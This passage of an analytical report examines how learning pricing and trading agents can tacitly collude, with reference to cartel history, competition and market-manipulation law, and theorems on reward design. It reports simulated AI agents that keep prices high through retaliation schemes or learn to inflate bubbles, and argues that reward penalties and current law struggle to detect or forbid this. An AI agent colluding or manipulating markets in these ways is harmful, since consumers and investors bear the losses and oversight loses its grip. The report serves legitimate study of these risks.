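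Trading volume and the other usual determinants of spreads did not explain the pattern, and Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were colluding implicitly. Newspapers reported their findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths, and the spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. A change in costs is unlikely to explain a fall that coincided with the news reports.

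Investigators could not tell from the quotes alone how the dealers had coordinated. Some of the stocks had dozens of dealers, which should have made a tacit understanding fragile. But a dealer who narrowed the spread attracted little extra business, because brokers often sent their customers' orders to a preferred dealer who promised to match the best quote. In 1996 the US Department of Justice accused 24 firms of following a common quoting convention. Investigators also found recorded telephone calls in which traders pressured others who had narrowed a spread. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to record and review a sample of their traders' calls. Investors' lawsuits ended in settlements of about a billion dollars.

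The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, also introduced order-handling rules in January 1997. Dealers had to display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes. If they offered better prices on private trading systems, they had to make those prices available to the public too. Ordinary investors could now undercut the dealers by offering to buy or sell at a price between the dealers' buying and selling prices. Barclay, Christie and colleagues (1999) found that spreads fell by about 30 per cent. The rules worked whether or not the dealers had an understanding, because they let in competitors who would not have been part of it.

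If learning programs avoided odd eighths today, investigators could find the pattern in the same way, but they would have no telephone calls to listen to.

### How far the comparison with sellers goes

Dealers who quote on a public screen see their rivals' exact prices almost at once, much as German petrol stations do, so the results of the pricing experiments probably apply best to them. Speculators see only a price that reflects everyone's combined orders. They can detect a rival's departure from collusion only if noise is low and they later learn what the asset was really worth. They would learn this for an option that expires tomorrow, but not for an ordinary share, because its true value never becomes known.

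Entry is also easier for a trading firm, which needs only the information and some capital, than for a petrol station, which needs a site and a permit. Suppose a third firm discovers that the contract in the example will pay 112 while the first two are still buying 300 each. Its best order is also 300, which raises the price to 109 and cuts each original firm's profit from 1,800 to 900. Dou and colleagues hold the number of speculators fixed during each simulation, so their experiments leave out entry, which weakened collusion among Calvano and colleagues' sellers.

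The number of competitors is harder to judge. Thousands of firms trade in large markets, but only a few may have the same information about a particular option at the same moment. Firms may also use similar software, and a March 2025 draft by Dou and colleagues compares reliance on similar foundation models to a hub-and-spoke arrangement. They think a speculator is unlikely to adopt a better algorithm to exploit the others' bias, because the others would then upgrade too and the profits would disappear. This argument is weak, since it applies to any cartel member tempted to undercut, and the firm that upgrades first keeps the extra profit until its rivals catch up.

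In the petrol market, motorists pay for collusion. In the simulated market with many information-insensitive investors, the losses depend on the level of noise.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Profit of each speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Most of these losses would also occur under competition, since informed traders always profit at the expense of others. Competitive speculators would earn about 49 each in this market, so collusion adds roughly 10 to the total losses. The information-insensitive investors bear this extra loss. Noise traders lose about the same as under competition, because their losses depend on how far their own orders move the price, and collusion hardly changes that. Less accurate prices can also harm people who don't trade, for example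 when a company relies on market prices to plan an investment.

Wide spreads are similar to high petrol prices, because everyone who trades with the dealers pays for them. It is less clear that two execution agents cause harm when they stop racing each other to sell, because part of the gain may go to the savers whose shares they are selling.

### Whether this is collusion at all

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) questions how Dou and colleagues can speak of collusion when they say in their abstract that there is no agreement, communication or intent. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and that the word suggests wrongdoing.

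Dou and colleagues addressed this point in their paper, which appeared before Brown's article. They define collusion by behaviour and expressly set aside the intent that legal definitions emphasise. By this definition, traders collude if they jointly earn more than in the competitive equilibrium and each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by departing from its strategy. Dou also told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable. An outcome can conflict with that aim even if nobody intended it.

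This answers the complaint about the word, but the definition is very broad. Two human traders who each buy 300 contracts because they dislike risk would meet both conditions, and few people would accuse them of colluding. Dou and colleagues compare over-pruning to risk aversion and concede that it may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology. Brown's title seems fair for over-pruning. It fits the price trigger less well, because those speculators hold back only as long as the price suggests that the others are doing so too, and profits fall to the competitive level once they can no longer check.

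### Evidence from real markets

No field study appears to show trading agents learning to collude. Goldstein told the European Central Bank's forum that empirical analysis is "not readily available given data limitations". *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls tacit collusion the leading concern about learning agents in financial markets, but the trading study it relies on most is a simulation by Dou and colleagues. Their March 2025 draft mentions a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour, but it gives no data to support the remark.

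Learning programs operate in these markets. The SEC has approved a NASDAQ order type based on reinforcement learning, and hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets before using them. But researchers lack a record of which firm adopted which program and when, like the one Friberg had for Swedish petrol stations.

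## What competition law and market abuse law forbid

In the NASDAQ case, investigators had recordings of traders pressing one another to keep spreads wide. Competition law in the United States and Europe relies heavily on such evidence because it prohibits agreements between competitors but not tacit collusion. One clause of the European market abuse rules depends instead on how a firm's trading affects prices, whether or not anyone agreed to it, so it can apply to some learning agents that competition law can't reach.

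Four cases help to show where the legal limits lie. Two firms may each run their own learning agent without contacting each other. Two firms may buy their software from the same vendor. A manager may notice that prices have risen, guess the reason and leave the agent running. Or a firm may train its agent against copies of that agent before using it.

### Agreements under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Harrington explains that courts have in effect replaced these three terms with "agreement", which the Supreme Court has described as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Even if two managers who both follow a trigger strategy seem to fit that description, courts also consider how they reached their understanding, and plaintiffs need evidence that tends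 to exclude independent action. Successful cases have almost always involved some overt communication.

Judge Richard Posner wrote that section 1 does not require sellers to compete, and that "it just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". A firm may therefore raise its price in the hope that its competitors will follow. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful even when it leads to the monopoly price.

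In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, explained that courts tolerate tacit collusion because they have no workable remedy. He thought such pricing undesirable, but reasoned that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. In the two-seller market, if a rival cuts its price to 1.58 and seems likely to stay there, a seller that cares only about its profit in each round should charge about 1.52. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study answered the same cut with about 1.54. A court that saw only this response could not tell whether it was retaliation or ordinary competition.

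Harrington applies these rules to two managers who each adopt a learning program without knowing that the other has done the same. After some months prices and profits rise, and each manager independently decides to keep the program. Harrington concludes that neither firm has violated section 1, because nobody communicated and neither manager foresaw that the programs would collude. This would still be true if a manager later found out that the rival also uses a program.

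His point about foresight is weaker now than it was in 2019, since a manager who has read about the pricing experiments could well expect the programs to collude. But expecting a rival to keep its price high does not amount to an agreement with that rival. A manager who notices the high prices and leaves the program running is doing roughly what Posner described as lawful.

Harrington doubts that a court would accept that the programs themselves had made an agreement. He cites the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Pricing programs might likewise coordinate without understanding that they are restricting competition. Philosophers dispute Searle's argument, and it is harder to apply confidently to language models that write down plans about price wars, as some of Fish and colleagues' agents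 did. But those notes record only what one seller expects of another, and human sellers may lawfully act on such expectations.

Some lawyers argue that firms have no excuse, because programmers can always program compliance with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that compliance would only bar an agent from communicating in ways that are illegal for managers. A developer could impose this as a hard constraint. Calvano and colleagues' sellers already satisfy it, because they can only set prices, and they still reached a profit gain of 0.85.

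### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In 1972 the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination between firms that falls short of a concluded agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". The court also requires each firm to decide its conduct independently, which rules out direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor. But firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or will probably do, so parallel pricing is also lawful in the EU unless coordination is the only plausible explanation for it.

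The 2016 Eturas judgment shows how little contact a concerted practice requires. Eturas, which ran an online booking platform for Lithuanian travel agencies, sent them a message about a limit on discounts and built a 3 per cent cap into the system. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, an authority can establish a concerted practice if the agencies knew about the common system, tacitly assented to it and failed to distance themselves publicly. An agency could therefore be liable without replying to the message.

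This reasoning does not easily extend to the manager who notices high prices and does nothing. The travel agencies had received a message about a restriction on a platform they shared, while the manager has only observed the market and has no proposal to object to. The Mondaq briefing concludes that Article 101 does not cover programs that converge on high prices without human agreement or awareness. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, calls this the "Digital Eye" scenario and treats it as a gap in Article 101. It is less certain how a court would treat a firm that knows of the coordination but has had no contact with its competitor.

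British law uses the same two concepts in the Chapter I prohibition of the Competition Act 1998, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. The CMA can also conduct market investigations. According to its *AI and collusion* (2026), these may allow it to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. Its remedies can include ordering a company to sell part of its business.

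The CMA makes this point about programs that react predictably to market events, but the same reasoning should apply to programs that learn. This power comes closest, among the British and European ones, to covering two programs that learn independently. But it is a power to repair a market and doesn't create a rule that either firm could have broken, so a developer can't translate it into a penalty or a hard constraint.

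A few days later, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) used the term "agentic collusion" for the risk that competing firms' agents will weaken competition by interacting. It also stated that businesses remain responsible for the outcomes of pricing decisions shaped by AI. A firm therefore can't defend itself by blaming its program, but this responsibility doesn't turn lawful parallel pricing into a concerted practice.

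In advice that goes further than the prohibition, the CMA suggests that firms using language models to set prices test how the models respond to different wordings of their instructions and add explicit constraints against collusion. Fish and colleagues found that ordinary differences in wording had a large effect on prices, which supports testing. A bare instruction not to collude deserves less trust, because sellers can charge high prices without classifying this as collusion.

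### A prohibition on certain pricing algorithms

Courts focus on communication because they can't see a manager's strategy. Harrington argues that investigators can see an algorithm's strategy by examining the program or running it. He therefore proposes to make certain pricing algorithms unlawful in themselves, even without proof of an agreement. Firms could charge any price they liked, but they could not use an algorithm that keeps prices high through a reward-punishment scheme. Unlike section 1, this rule could apply to two independent learners, and a manager who kept such an agent running could not argue in defence that they had never spoken to a competitor.

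For a market with only two possible prices, he suggests prohibiting any algorithm that bases its price on the rival's past prices. He doesn't recommend this for real markets, where even a perfectly competitive seller often has to lower its price when its rival does.

To choose a better definition, Harrington would have researchers simulate many markets and look for properties that appear in the algorithms when prices are high but not when they are competitive. They would then repeat the simulations with those algorithms prohibited and check that collusion became rarer without distorting competitive prices. He compares possible definitions by their likelihood ratio:

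likelihood ratio = P(prohibited | collusive) / P(prohibited | competitive)

A definition of collusive algorithms can have a high likelihood ratio and still catch mostly competitive firms. Suppose it covers 90 per cent of collusive algorithms and 15 per cent of competitive ones, a ratio of 6. If only 50 of 1,000 firms use collusive algorithms, it would catch 45 of them and about 143 competitive firms. A very narrow definition may also have a high ratio but miss most collusion.

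Harrington is optimistic that a good definition exists. Firms adopt pricing software to estimate demand, respond quickly to changing conditions and tailor prices to customers, and he argues that none of this requires influencing what rivals charge. But in later work by Baek and colleagues, sellers reach high prices through the way they estimate demand, without rewarding or punishing anyone. Harrington's rule would not cover these sellers, or Q-learners that charge high prices only because they have failed to discover a profitable undercut.

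Proof would be difficult as well. An investigator can read a Q-learner's pricing rule from its table, but has to test a neural network with a selection of past prices, costs and demand conditions. The program may also have changed since the period under investigation, although a firm could be required to keep dated copies.

Harrington suggests section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition", as a legal basis. The commission has used it against firms that invited a competitor to collude, even when there was no evidence that the competitor accepted. It has not been tested in court against a program's pricing rule.

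### Rules for shared software

Competitors that use the same vendor could have coordinated through it, but that possibility doesn't make the arrangement unlawful. In a 2017 note quoted by Harrington, the US Department of Justice said that if competitors unknowingly buy the same pricing software, the software might align their prices, but the firms would not have reached an agreement.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued operators on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed pricing software from the same company. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2025. The guests had by then dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another. The court held that a series of ordinary software licences did not restrain competition merely because competitors had all signed one. The guests had not alleged that the software passed confidential information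 between the hotels.

Confidential data was central to the Justice Department's case against RealPage. The department alleged that RealPage had trained its software on sensitive information from competing landlords, and that some of the software's features limited rent decreases and aligned landlords' prices. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data when recommending rents, to train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old, and to accept a monitor. The settlement was awaiting court approval when Mondaq summarised it in 2026. Two landlords with separate learning agents that read only advertised rents could satisfy all these data restrictions and still collude tacitly.

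Defence lawyers object that even the case against a common vendor can lead to companies being punished for an innocent choice. In an interview published by Mondaq, Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, points out that competitors may all choose a product simply because it is good. He argues that no company in these cases called a competitor or made its use of the software conditional on others using it.

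California and New York have responded with new statutes. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. Under the definition quoted in Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability*, a common pricing algorithm is one that two or more persons use and that uses "competitor data" to influence a price or commercial term. The quoted definition doesn't require the data to be confidential. But a plaintiff still has to prove the agreement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) described an earlier version of the bill as a clarification of existing law.

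Another provision, which Pillsbury (2025) describes as a stand-alone prohibition, forbids coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommendation. Neither provision concerns firms that develop separate tools. According to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, businesses using their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected".

According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint under the state's main competition statute now needs only to make an agreement plausible and no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. A lawsuit over two independent learners might therefore survive long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain the code, though they would still lose if they found no agreement.

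New York's law applies only to residential rents and took effect on 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). It changes what counts as an agreement. Under the provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, a landlord makes an unlawful agreement by setting rents, knowingly or with reckless disregard, on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Nobody has to show that the landlord had contact with another landlord.

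Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) describes tools that rely only on one landlord's own data as generally safe and tools that pool data from unrelated landlords as risky. A landlord's own learning agent that collects rivals' advertised rents falls between the two, because it pools no confidential information but doesn't rely solely on its owner's data. The wording of New York's law might therefore cover some independent agents, at least in housing, though legislators were concerned with shared ones. Opponents are challenging the law in court.

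Recent investigations have a similar focus:

| Authority | Suspected or alleged conduct |
|---|---|
| CMA, February 2026 | Hotel chains shared sensitive information through a data provider |
| Polish authority, September 2025 | Banks used a common credit database and internal information to coordinate loan prices |
| Polish authority, September 2025 | Drug wholesalers exchanged price and sales data through IT systems |
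| US Department of Justice, since 2023 | Meat processors exchanged sensitive information through Agri Stats, a data company |

The European Commission may be looking at a wider range of conduct. Mondaq reports that Linsey McCallum, then a senior official in its competition department, indicated in July 2025 that several cartel investigations involved algorithmic pricing. A cartel case under Article 101 needs an agreement or a concerted practice, so these investigations presumably also concern some form of contact.

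Authorities also depend on people who come forward. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels and has extended its leniency policy to firms that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Neither measure is much use against independent learners, because there is no agreement for an employee to report.

### Market manipulation in the European Union

Trading firms are subject to competition law too, and the Justice Department brought its case against the NASDAQ dealers under the Sherman Act. Trading firms must also obey market abuse law, which covers insider dealing, the unlawful disclosure of inside information and market manipulation. If the two firms in the example of the option that will pay 112 worked out its value from public sources, they did not deal on inside information, which leaves the question of whether they manipulated the market.

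Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, defines manipulation, and Article 15 prohibits both committing and attempting it. The broadest clause of Article 12 covers transactions, orders and "any other behaviour" that has, or is likely to have, one of two effects:

- it gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price;
- it secures a price "at an abnormal or artificial level".

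The broad clause requires no agreement and does not mention knowledge or intent. The clause on spreading information, by contrast, applies only to people who knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false. Read literally, the broad clause could cover a firm whose program manipulated prices, even if nobody at the firm understood the program's strategy.

A narrow exemption applies if the firm establishes both that it acted for legitimate reasons and that it followed an accepted market practice recognised by a regulator under Article 13. A wish to make a profit would not be enough. Ordinary trading is lawful mainly because it has neither of the two effects.

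Speculators who hold back their orders probably don't cause these effects either. In the option example, every order the two firms place moves the price towards the true value. The price stops at 106 instead of 108 because of the 200 contracts they don't buy. "Any other behaviour" might cover holding back, but a regulator would then have to decide how many contracts each firm ought to have bought. The punishment phase is even harder to describe as manipulation, because the firms return to buying 400 contracts each and the price becomes more accurate.

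Dealers who avoid odd eighths widen the spread between their buying and selling prices, but the midpoint may be exactly right. Article 12 separately mentions "unfair trading conditions", in a provision about a person, or "persons acting in collaboration", who secure a dominant position over supply or demand. It doesn't define collaboration, but the word ordinarily suggests working together. That would cover dealers who telephone each other and perhaps traders who knowingly follow a common program, but it fits poorly with two programs that have never had contact.

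The regulation applies more readily to the speculators that learned to create a bubble and then sell, in the follow-up to the trading experiments by Dou and colleagues. Article 12 expressly mentions algorithmic trading strategies, which count as manipulation if they create a misleading signal, in particular by "entering orders to initiate or exacerbate a trend". Each speculator's orders could meet this test on their own, so a regulator would not need to prove collaboration.

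More detailed EU rules, reproduced by Better Regulation, likewise treat collusion as an optional feature of conduct that is already manipulative when one trader does it alone. One of their examples is buying a company's shares after their first public sale to push the price to an artificial level, "also by colluding parties".

### Intent in American manipulation law

American law depends more on the trader's state of mind. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that moves a security's price or creates the appearance of active trading, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. The offence requires proof of that purpose but not of an agreement, since one trader can commit it alone.

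Section 10(b) of the same act prohibits manipulative and deceptive devices more generally. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that negligence was not enough for a private claim under this section, though many lower courts accept recklessness. In commodity and derivatives markets, the traditional manipulation offence requires specific intent to create an artificial price. A rule that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted in 2011 also covers reckless use of a manipulative device. The spoofing ban covers orders that a trader intends to cancel before they are carried out.

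Two independent learners that place small orders are unlikely to violate any of these rules. Nobody at either firm intended to mislead other traders, and buying 300 contracts instead of 400 doesn't deceive anyone. If a manager notices the pattern and lets it continue, that knowledge doesn't make the conduct manipulative.

The bubble would be different, because speculators profit from it when other investors follow the rising price, which resembles inducing others to buy. If the firm's staff did not know that their program was doing this, purpose would be hard to prove. Once a manager understood the strategy and kept the program running, a regulator could argue that the manager was at least reckless.

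In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argue that trading agents of this kind could learn manipulation or tacit collusion by themselves, and that their opacity makes liability rules based on human intent and causation difficult to apply. The problem of intent is greater under American law than under the broad clause in Article 12. But opacity is also a problem in Europe, where a regulator must still detect the conduct and decide who is responsible. In *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, Azzutti doubts that European enforcement is a credible deterrent, partly because trading is spread across many countries' markets. Article 12 extends liability to individuals who take part in the decision to trade. It is unclear who that is when a program chose the order, though it might be the employee who approved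 the program's use.

Financial regulators have so far mostly issued warnings. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published one in *The Future of Agentic AI*, a March 2026 paper from the DRCF, the forum through which it cooperates with the CMA and two other regulators. The paper notes that agents based on language models have kept prices high or coordinated quantities in simulations without being told to. Because this evidence comes from controlled settings, the DRCF only recommends caution and suggests that new monitoring tools may be necessary.

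### The four cases compared

The table gives the most likely answers under current law. Several are predictions, because no court seems to have ruled on independent learning agents.

| Case | Section 1 and Article 101 | EU market manipulation | US market manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | Lawful | Unlawful only if trading misleads or makes the price artificial | Lawful unless someone intended to manipulate or was reckless |
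| Two firms using one vendor | Unlawful if they agreed, or in the EU knowingly accepted a common restriction | Same test; knowingly using a common program may count as collaboration | Same test; a shared vendor does not prove intent |
| A firm that notices and continues | Probably lawful without contact | Same test; knowledge is not required | Knowledge may establish intent or recklessness if the trading is manipulative |
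| A firm that trained against copies of itself | Lawful | Same test for trading; training could be evidence of an attempt | Training could be evidence of intent |

Section 1 and Article 101 both require at least two firms, and training an agent against its own copies happens inside one. A developer may have an innocent reason to train an agent this way, since a copy is often the only capable opponent available in a simulator. The re-pairing experiments suggest that much of the coordination a Q-learner acquires from playing its copies would disappear when it met a competitor's agent.

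The firm's legal position changes if it sells the trained agent to that competitor. Copies that learned to coordinate in the simulator would then set both firms' prices in the market. If the agent used competitor data, the two firms would be using a common pricing algorithm as California defines it, but a plaintiff would still have to show that its use was part of an agreement. Documents showing that the seller expected the copies to keep prices high, and told the buyer so, would be strong evidence of one.

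## The argument that one agent's reward cannot express collusion

Competition law mostly leaves two independent learning agents alone, so preventing them from colluding falls largely to the people who train them. A penalty in the agent's reward is the natural tool. The argument that it can't work has four steps:

1. A developer computes a reward term from what one agent observes and does.
2. Whether that agent's conduct is collusive also depends on the rival's policy, on what both agents would do off path, and on the competitive price.
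3. Two markets can therefore give an agent the same record although only one of them is collusive.
4. So no reward term penalises the agent in the collusive market and spares it in the other.

The first step follows from the definition of a reward term, which is computed from one seller's record. That record includes the seller's own price, its rival's price if that is public, its sales and its profit, but not the rival's program, the rival's costs or the customers who looked at both products and bought neither.

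The second step holds on each of the usual definitions of collusion. If every supra-competitive price counts, whether sellers are colluding depends on the competitive price, which in turn depends on demand and both sellers' costs. If collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme, as Harrington proposes, it depends on how the rival would respond to a price cut. The re-pairing experiments are also consistent with this step. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that most of the coordination disappeared when a frozen seller met a new partner, even though the seller itself had not changed.

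The third step needs a proof, and constructing the two markets provides one.

### Two markets with the same record

Suppose the standard two-seller market has 1,000 buyers and both sellers charge 1.77, close to where Calvano and colleagues' sellers usually settled. They maintain this price with the forgiving scheme, answering any departure with one round at 1.473. The best undercut, to about 1.60, gains 30 in one round and costs 93 in the next, after discounting, so neither seller has a reason to cut its price. The pair is collusive under every definition discussed so far.

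The second market needs to make 1.77 the competitive price. Let μ stand for product differentiation, which is 0.25 in the standard market. Quality stays at 2 and cost at 1, and the condition for the competitive price becomes

p − 1 = μ / (1 − q),

where q is each seller's share of the buyers. When both charge 1.77, that share is

q = e^(0.23/μ) / (2 · e^(0.23/μ) + 1).

With μ at 0.25, q is 0.417 and the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.429. This is well below the markup of 0.77, so a seller in the standard market would gain from a price cut if its rival didn't respond. The right-hand side rises with μ and reaches 0.77 when μ is about 0.476 and q is 0.382.

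Each seller in the second market now serves 38.2 per cent of the buyers instead of 41.7 per cent, so the market has to be about 9 per cent larger (0.417/0.382 ≈ 1.09) for the sales to match. Each seller there charges 1.77 in every round, whatever the other does, because that is the best it can do for itself.

| | Collusive market | Competitive twin |
|---|---|---|
| Product differentiation (μ) | 0.25 | 0.476 |
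| Buyers | 1,000 | 1,091 |
| Competitive price | 1.473 | 1.77 |
| Price both sellers charge | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Sales per seller | 417 | 417 |
| Profit per seller | 321 | 321 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 166 | 257 |

A seller's own price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit are the same in both markets in every round. Any formula gives the same number for the same inputs, so a penalty computed from this record applies in both markets or in neither. This remains true if the formula uses the market's whole history, or if it is a neural network trained to recognise cartels.

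Every price above 1.473, not only 1.77, is competitive in some market, because the right-hand side of the condition grows without limit as the products become more different. Even the monopoly price of 1.925 is competitive in a market where μ is about 0.604 and there are 5 per cent more buyers.

Knowing the demand curve would identify the twin, but it still wouldn't reveal whether a reward-punishment scheme exists, because the punishments stay off path.

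### Tasks that no reward expresses

The twins concern what goes into a reward term. Computer scientists have also asked what a reward can express when its designer knows the whole environment.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. A Markov reward depends on the current situation and action, and possibly on the next situation, but not on earlier history. A designer might describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward.

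One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each situation. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both situations.

The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. Suppose a seller notes only whether its rival's last price was high (h) or low (l), and then charges a high price (H) or a low one (L) itself. A developer who wants to forbid retaliation without dictating a price would accept "always high" and "always low". The developer would reject "match", which charges a high price after a high one and a low price after a low one, and also its reverse. If the rival's price is high in 90 per cent of rounds regardless of what the seller does, the average rewards are:

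- always high: 0.9 · r(h, H) + 0.1 · r(l, H)
- always low: 0.9 · r(h, L) + 0.1 · r(l, L)
- match: 0.9 · r(h, H) + 0.1 · r(l, L)
- reverse: 0.9 · r(h, L) + 0.1 · r(l, H)

The first two lines add up to the same total as the last two. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the developer chooses for r. A Markov reward can favour low prices, but in this setting it cannot discourage responding to the rival as such. The equality depends on the rival ignoring the seller's prices, and may fail if the rival reacts to them.

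Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is closer to the problem of off-path punishment. Two policies that differ only in a situation the agent never reaches earn the same reward, so no reward can rank one above the other. The same is true of a seller that would punish an undercut and one that wouldn't, as long as nobody undercuts.

These cases also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. At nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. But they also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so a developer with a complete model of the market wouldn't have to guess.

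### Tasks about what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can follow this instruction without ever returning, because it only requires that returning stay possible. They call tasks about what is possible modal. The reward for a modal task depends on the situation, the action and the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action.

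The theorem shows that, in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function makes no real difference.

Collusion looks like a modal matter because the instruction "Don't charge a price that only the threat of retaliation makes worthwhile" concerns what would happen after a price cut. From a single seller's point of view, the rival's reactions are part of the transition function. If the analogy with modal tasks is right, a developer who knew the demand and the rival's policy could translate the instruction into an ordinary reward, but that reward would be wrong for a different rival. Skalse and Abate think that needing a separate translation for each environment defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning,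 since people use it for environments they don't fully know.

However, the theorem sets a demanding standard, because the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate note that the problem becomes trivial if a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. A reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the chosen action and 0 otherwise is enough. A developer could use such a reward to make a seller charge 1.473, but would have to know that 1.473 is the competitive price. In the twin, the competitive price is 1.77. Abel and colleagues likewise show that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

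Another of Skalse and Abate's results concerns the difference between penalties and constraints. Suppose a firm wants its agent to meet a standard of compliance first and maximise profit only after that. Except in degenerate cases, no single reward ranks policies in this order, because it can only trade compliance against profit at a fixed rate, such as one unit of compliance for five of profit. But the result applies to every kind of compliance, so it can't show that collusion is harder to penalise than other misconduct.

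These theorems are about a single agent in a fixed environment. They apply to a market if the rival's policy is frozen, because the rival is then part of the environment. When both sellers are learning, each seller's environment changes during training, and the theorems no longer apply directly. Extending them to collusion is therefore an inference, although the twins don't depend on it.

### Penalties that cancel out

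Reward shaping is the practice of adding terms to a reward to help an agent learn faster. A badly chosen term can make the agent pursue the added reward instead of its real task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of term that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every situation, and adds

F = δ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

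to the reward at each step, where δ is the agent's discount factor. The agent's optimal policy stays the same.

A term of this form can look like a penalty on high prices. Let the potential be minus the average price in the last round, and let δ be 0.95. The added term is then the old price minus 0.95 times the new one. If both sellers have been charging 1.473 and move up to 1.77, the term is 1.473 − 0.95 × 1.77, a charge of about 0.21. But in every later round at 1.77 they receive 0.05 × 1.77, or 0.0885, compared with about 0.074 if they had stayed at 1.473. The discounted total is

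−0.2085 + 0.95 × 0.0885/0.05 = 1.473,

and staying at 1.473 is worth 0.07365/0.05, which is also 1.473. The sellers get the whole charge back over time.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended this result to several agents. For a given starting situation, the term adds the same amount to an agent's total reward whatever anyone does, so best responses and Nash equilibria don't change. If collusion was an equilibrium before the developer added such a term, it still is afterwards. *ARMS* (2026), a method for shaping the rewards of several agents automatically, still builds on the 2011 result.

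This rules out one family of penalties but doesn't show that all penalties fail. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient. If a term based on the current and next situations lacks this form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. A flat charge on every price above 1.50 lacks the form, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the charge to fail.

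A reward term that doesn't change a game's equilibria can still change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first agent could choose a safe outcome worth 9, or enter a state in which the two agents earned 10 if they picked the same action and lost 10 if they didn't. Q-learners without shaping coordinated on the best outcome 72 per cent of the time. A well-chosen potential raised this to 100 per cent, and a badly chosen one lowered it to zero, with the agents settling for the safe outcome. When Devlin and Kudenko instead added a large bonus, not based on a potential, for failing to coordinate, the agents learned not to coordinate, which was not an equilibrium of the original game.

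Adding a potential-based term to a Q-learner's reward is equivalent to changing its initial Q-values. Overly optimistic initial values could lead the pricing agents to high prices without any punishment. Because a repeated pricing game has many equilibria, a potential-based term might steer sellers towards competitive or collusive prices without changing any equilibrium.

### What experiments reveal

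The collusive market and its twin produce the same record only while prices stay constant. If a seller tries a price of 1.60 for one round while its rival stays at 1.77, it sells 585 units in the collusive market and 512 in the twin. Its profit rises from 321 to 351 in the collusive market and falls to 307 in the twin. Learning agents experiment constantly early in training, so a reward term that used the full training history could distinguish the two markets.

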